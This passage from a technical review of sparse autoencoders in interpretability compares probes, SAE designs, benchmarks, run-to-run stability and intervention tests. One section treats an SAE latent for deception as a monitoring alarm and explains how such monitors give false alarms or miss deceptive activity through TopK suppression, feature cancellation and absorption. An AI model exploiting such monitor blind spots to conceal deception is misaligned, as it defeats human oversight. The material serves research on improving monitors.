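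A trained linear probe can do better than projection because it learns a filter from labelled examples, so it can learn to ignore features that overlap with the concept. But it learns this only for the combinations in its training data. If source 1 always occurs with source 2 in the training data, a probe for source 1 can rely partly on source 2, and it then fails when source 1 occurs with source 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data by leaving certain combinations of sources out of training. With up to 500 sources, a sparse solver that had learned its own dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.92 on unseen combinations, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With more sources, the solver learned a poor dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

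On Gemma 2 2B, the ranking was the same but the differences were small. Classifiers that used the solver's activities averaged 95.8% on eight sets of texts, compared with 95.6% for probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The texts were not chosen to include new combinations, so this comparison did not test the main weakness of probes.

### Watching a single latent

Errors in reading a source's activity matter most when someone uses a latent as an alarm. Suppose source 2 in the running example is a feature for deception, source 1 is a harmless feature for fiction, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the projection onto v₂ exceeds 0.7. Fiction alone triggers the alarm once its activity exceeds about 1.17. If this happens at one token in 1,000 and deception occurs at one in 10,000, there are about ten false alarms for every instance of deception, even if the monitor catches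 every instance.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more weak activity. Some misses don't depend on the monitor's threshold. In a text that activates many other features, stronger latents could keep a TopK latent at zero even though the deceptive content is the same. A feature with a negative overlap can also cancel the signal, as in the example at 120 degrees, where an activity of 0.3 came out as zero. Absorption also causes misses. Shi and colleagues report that the latent for words starting with S scored an F1 of 0.81 against a trained probe, even though it did not activate on "short". A latent can therefore have a fairly good overall score while missing a whole category of cases, and lowering the alarm threshold cannot recover a reading of exactly zero.

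A slower solver could check each alarm by reading the latent that raised it together with the latents that overlap with it. This would take little compute because alarms are rare, and it would remove many false alarms if the directions are good. It would not catch missed events, since they never trigger the second reading. To find those, a developer would have to run the solver on a sample of tokens that raised no alarm, or monitor the encoder's values before the sparsity rule sets them to zero.

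## Checking whether the recovered sources are real

A neuroscientist who doubts that a component is real can compare it with an electrode recording of the same cell. Interpretability researchers can't make a similar check, because a network's activations are already an exact record of what it computed, and no further measurement would show which features they contain. Researchers know the true features only in data they have constructed.

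The available checks, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Check | What success shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The components rebuild the recording | Merged or contaminated directions may fit equally well |
| Stability across runs | The data and the training rule favour this answer | Every run may make the same mistake, such as hedging or absorption |
| Agreement with known sources | The method works on the constructed data | Real recordings may differ from those data |
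| Effect of an intervention | The output depends on this direction as its label predicts | The direction may still mix several sources |

Agreement with known sources tests a method, whereas an intervention tests a particular latent in a real network, so neither can replace the other.

### A good fit with missing features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 channels, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs the correct width and L0, which nobody knows for a real network. In one version of the data, all features were equally common, and in the other, some were up to 20,000 times more common than others.

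| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varying frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features varied in frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so the fit did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. When the frequencies were equal, the three failing designs still explained about 67%, although BatchTopK had found only 3 of the 3,200 features.

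In the version with varying frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance and the rarest half for less than 1%, so an SAE could miss that half and lose almost no accuracy. Rarity cannot explain the failures when all features are equally frequent, though. TopK found nearly all the directions in those data, so the other designs or their training must be at fault. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of active latents per sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

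These data are probably more crowded than real activations. When k of K features are active, a rough guide to the number of channels sparse recovery needs is k log(K/k). That comes to about 101 here, but the data have only 100 channels. For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, it is about 980, well below the model's 2,304 channels. However, the artificial features were independent, which should have made them easier to separate.

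#### Correlated features and hierarchies

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is larger and includes dependence between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 channels, with about 34 features active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is, and random correlations add further dependence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to a true feature, then scored the latent's direction by cosine similarity and its activity by F1.

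Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored somewhat lower and close to each other. Linear probes trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features better than any SAE did. Part of the gap is expected because an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own latent, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect SAEs for real models to be too narrow as well.

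Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, as OMP does, explained the most variance but scored poorly on directions and activities. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of channels from 256 to 1,536. With fewer channels, the features' directions overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, as expected, but the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, while their directions and activities became less accurate. They were using accidental overlaps between features to improve the fit.

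Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured the average similarity between true directions and their closest learned ones:

| SAE | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
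| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first in the original study, which did not include plain TopK. The two studies used slightly different scores, but differences in training probably explain more of the reversal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted their settings to the benchmark and added a special loss to revive inactive Matryoshka latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their smaller test. A ranking of SAE designs on constructed data therefore depends as much on how well someone trained each one as on the designs.

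### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can measure stability on any network, because they can compare the latents of two training runs without knowing the true features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as paired if the other run contains a direction whose cosine similarity with its own is above 0.7. Latents with similar directions can still have different activities, so a stricter count also requires the encoder weights to give the same one-to-one matching and pass the same threshold.

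Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of latents were shared between runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, where TopK SAEs with suitable design choices reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on language-model activations. On artificial data, this average also reliably indicated how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

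The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one is a count of latents above a threshold and the other is an average over all latents. An average of 0.80 could mean that 70% of latents match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.33. The SAEs also differed in size and training.

More training makes latents more stable, but only at some sparsity levels. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. With 256, stability stayed near zero however long training lasted. This casts some doubt on the advice to err on the side of a high L0 (the number of latents active per token), although the best L0 differs between models. Stability was also fairly predictable from a single run. A classifier using six statistics of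 each latent ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time, so researchers could screen a dictionary without retraining it.

Unstable latents can together occupy a stable subspace. To explain why, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) constructed data in which some features shared a low-dimensional subspace (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Their SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. For latents like these, reporting the subspace would be safer than reporting any single direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling the distinct latents from several runs, without losing explained variance.

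### Can a partly random SAE pass the tests?

On real activations, researchers usually judge SAEs by benchmarks, such as whether a language model can describe what a latent responds to. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE could do well on these benchmarks without learning some of its essential parts. They trained three handicapped versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
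- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights are random, and only the thresholds and directions learn.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
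|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

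The handicapped SAEs scored close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the two match, which slightly overstates the result. The probing score comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the one with a soft-frozen decoder, and no single version matched the trained SAE on every test. Over three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

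The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, which is far more than chance would give. But a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a feature, lowered the editing score only to 0.681, so the test does not seem to require accurate directions.

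*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain these results. Chanin used two controls. The first was a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B with the directions shuffled among its latents, so that almost every latent had the wrong one. The second was an entirely random SAE with the same L0.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
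| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and interpretability scores depend only on when the latents are active, so they cannot detect a wrong direction. An SAE with a frozen decoder can score well on both because its encoder is trained normally. The random SAE did clearly worse on every test, but it still scored 0.744 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The human labelling of ICA components had no comparable random control.

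These results cast more doubt on the metrics than on the SAEs. If a handicapped SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is weak evidence that the trained SAE found real features, but the trained SAE may still have found them. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and call their work a critique of evaluation. The stronger evidence against SAEs comes from the constructed data, where three of four designs missed most of the features.

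Better metrics are possible where people have labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with annotated concepts in two collections of photographs. Its matching scores fell sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and one of its measures fell almost to zero. But an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a partly trained one, so these metrics still need to be tested on the frozen versions.

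### Noise in the benchmarks

Chanin also ran the SAEBench tests five times on one unchanged SAE, with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
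| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted deletion, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a gap like the one between 0.69 and 0.72 in single-latent probing would mean little if it came from one run of each SAE on the smaller test.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted deletion have a worse problem than noise, because they can fail to give better SAEs higher scores. Chanin built versions of both tests for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and included an artificial SAE with perfect directions and activities. With 10 latents deleted, spurious correlation removal gave this perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). Targeted deletion scores with 10 latents deleted were almost unrelated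 to the accuracy of the directions (−0.03). On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents.

Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. That undercuts several earlier results, including AbsTopK's lead over TopK on spurious correlation removal, ReSAE's poor scores on the same test, and much of the reported benefit of whitening for ReLU SAEs. Sparse probing did better. When the probe could use 16 latents, correlations were 0.49 to 0.87 for features or combinations within the SAE's range. But almost every trained SAE scored close to the maximum, so sparse probing could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones.

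Small improvements in design are especially hard to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from random variation between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

### Controlling false discoveries

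A researcher who searches thousands of latents for one related to sentiment will find some that correlate with it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, a method from statistics. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M and looked for those that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive:

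1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but is made without using the sentiment labels.
2. Train a classifier on the latents and the copies together. For each latent, let W be the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
3. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

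and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to score worse than its copy as better, so the number of latents far below zero estimates how many irrelevant ones are equally far above it. Enkhbayar kept 129 latents with a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries among the 129 is at most 10%, or about 13 latents.

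The main assumption is that the copies imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be higher. Enkhbayar also treats the rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for sport could be genuine and still be useless for predicting sentiment.

Selection also doesn't show that a latent is a single source. A latent that merges several sources or contains background can still predict sentiment. Seven of the ten strongest latents in the study were active on more than half of the inputs, so some of the signal may well have come from something many inputs share. Knockoffs are useful for deciding which latents are related to a label once other checks have given some reason to trust the latents.

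### Deleting and forcing latents

Bal tested whether latents with the right directions also have the right effects, using the small network with eight channels and 22 well-represented features. For each feature, Bal took the latent whose direction was most similar to the feature's, deleted it while the feature was present, and compared the change in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs.

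The SAE with four active latents had matched all 22 directions, but two of the matched latents were never active when their features were present alone. In the SAE with 13 active latents, this happened with 17 of the 22. Bal's summary describes this 77% as a share of the features that passed the usual matching threshold, but most of these latents were poor matches, since that SAE had recovered only about 11% of the features. A repeat of the experiment produced somewhat different SAEs and gives a fairer comparison. Among matches with a similarity of at least 0.90, 2 of 22 latents in the better SAE and 3 of 18 in the worse one were never active when their features were present alone.

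The silent matches in the better SAE had similarities above 0.999. Some pairs of features had opposite directions in the network, as in the earlier example where h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and because a latent's activity cannot be negative, it responds to only one of the two features. The usual matching score ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counts both features as recovered.

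Deleting such a latent has no effect on the second feature, because the latent was already at zero. But when Bal forced it to a negative value, the second feature's output changed 143 to 310 times as much as the others did. The latent steered the feature well even though it could not detect it. A developer who wants to use a latent to detect a concept should test whether it responds to that concept, even if steering with it works well.

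Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example sentences. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven was silent. One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves the cause open. This pattern could arise because the latent absorbed some of the shared background or because the estimated directions contain errors.

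Barez and colleagues suggest three criteria for interventions. Deleting a latent should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating only that latent should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and the effects should match the concept and nothing else (specificity). A latent that fails the first criterion may still be meaningful, because other latents can carry the same information. Passing all three would be strong evidence that the network uses the latent's direction, but it would not prove that the direction is a single feature. A latent whose direction combines "dog" and "animal" would probably pass a test for dogs, since making a text more about dogs also makes it more about animals.

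### A test with a strong background

None of these constructed data sets has a background as dominant as those in real recordings. Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Bal added a background. SynthSAEBench adds a constant vector of length 0.5 to activations with an average length of 28. This vector adds no variance and accounts for about 0.03% of the average squared length. In contrast, the background dominated the variance of the striatum recording, and the part that Temporal Feature Analysis predicted from context made up most of the reconstruction's length in language models.

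The CNMF-E simulations combined known neurons with a strong background, and researchers could do the same for SAEs. SynthSAEBench is a convenient starting point because users can change any part of its data. The new activations would be

x(t) = Dc(t) + m + Gu(t)

where Dc(t) is the sum of the known features, m is a constant vector, and G has r columns of length one at right angles to one another. The r numbers in u(t) are the background's activities, which vary but are almost never zero.

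| Setting | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background's share of the variance | 0, 15%, 50%, 90% | 15% resembles the predictable part of language-model activations, and 90% resembles a calcium movie |
| Rank r | 1, 25, 100 | The predictable part varied in 20 to 30 dimensions |
| Length of m | Zero, or three times the typical variation | Shows separately whether the decoder bias can absorb a constant |
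| Persistence of u(t) | None, or a half-life of about 70 tokens | Allows a fair test of methods that use the order of tokens |

If the features have a total variance of V, a background that makes up a share ρ of the combined variance must have a variance of ρV/(1 − ρ). For a 90% share, that is nine times the variance of the features. Some features should last as long as the background does, or a method could separate the two just by how quickly they change. A harder version of the test would also make certain features more common when a background activity is high, as words about courts are more common in legal texts.

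The usual scores would be misleading here. With the background at 90%, an SAE that rebuilt only the background would explain 90% of the variance without finding a single feature. Similarity to the true directions is not enough either. Suppose that a feature has direction a, the background has direction b at right angles to it, and the latent learns a + 0.5b. Its similarity to a is still 0.89, which passes a threshold of 0.8, although a fifth of its squared length is background. The test should therefore score:

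- how accurately the SAE recovers the features' directions and activities, compared with the same features without a background
- what share of each latent's squared length lies in the background's subspace, minus the share for the matching feature (for r = 25, a random direction would have about 3% there)
- how strongly the activities of two latents correlate when their true features are independent
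- how well dense latents, or a separate background term, rebuild Gu(t) as a whole, without having to match its individual axes

A researcher could then compare an ordinary SAE with versions that subtract the mean, whiten the data, remove the leading principal components or model the context, training each several times. The researcher should also train an SAE on the data with the *true* background subtracted. If the ordinary SAE does much worse than this one, the background is causing the errors. If both do equally badly, the problem is separating the features from one another, and better background removal will not help.

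### A checklist for a claimed feature

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may fit equally well. Anyone who wants to claim more for a particular latent should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does it do better than latents from a partly random SAE, by more than the noise in the test?
2. How many latents did the researchers search before choosing it, and did they confirm the choice on new data?
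3. Do other training runs and other dictionary widths produce a latent with a similar direction that is active at the same tokens?
4. How often is it silent when the concept is present, and how often is it active when the concept is absent?
5. How much of its direction and activity comes from the shared background?
6. Does deleting it weaken the expected behaviour, and does activating it produce that behaviour, with little effect on anything else?
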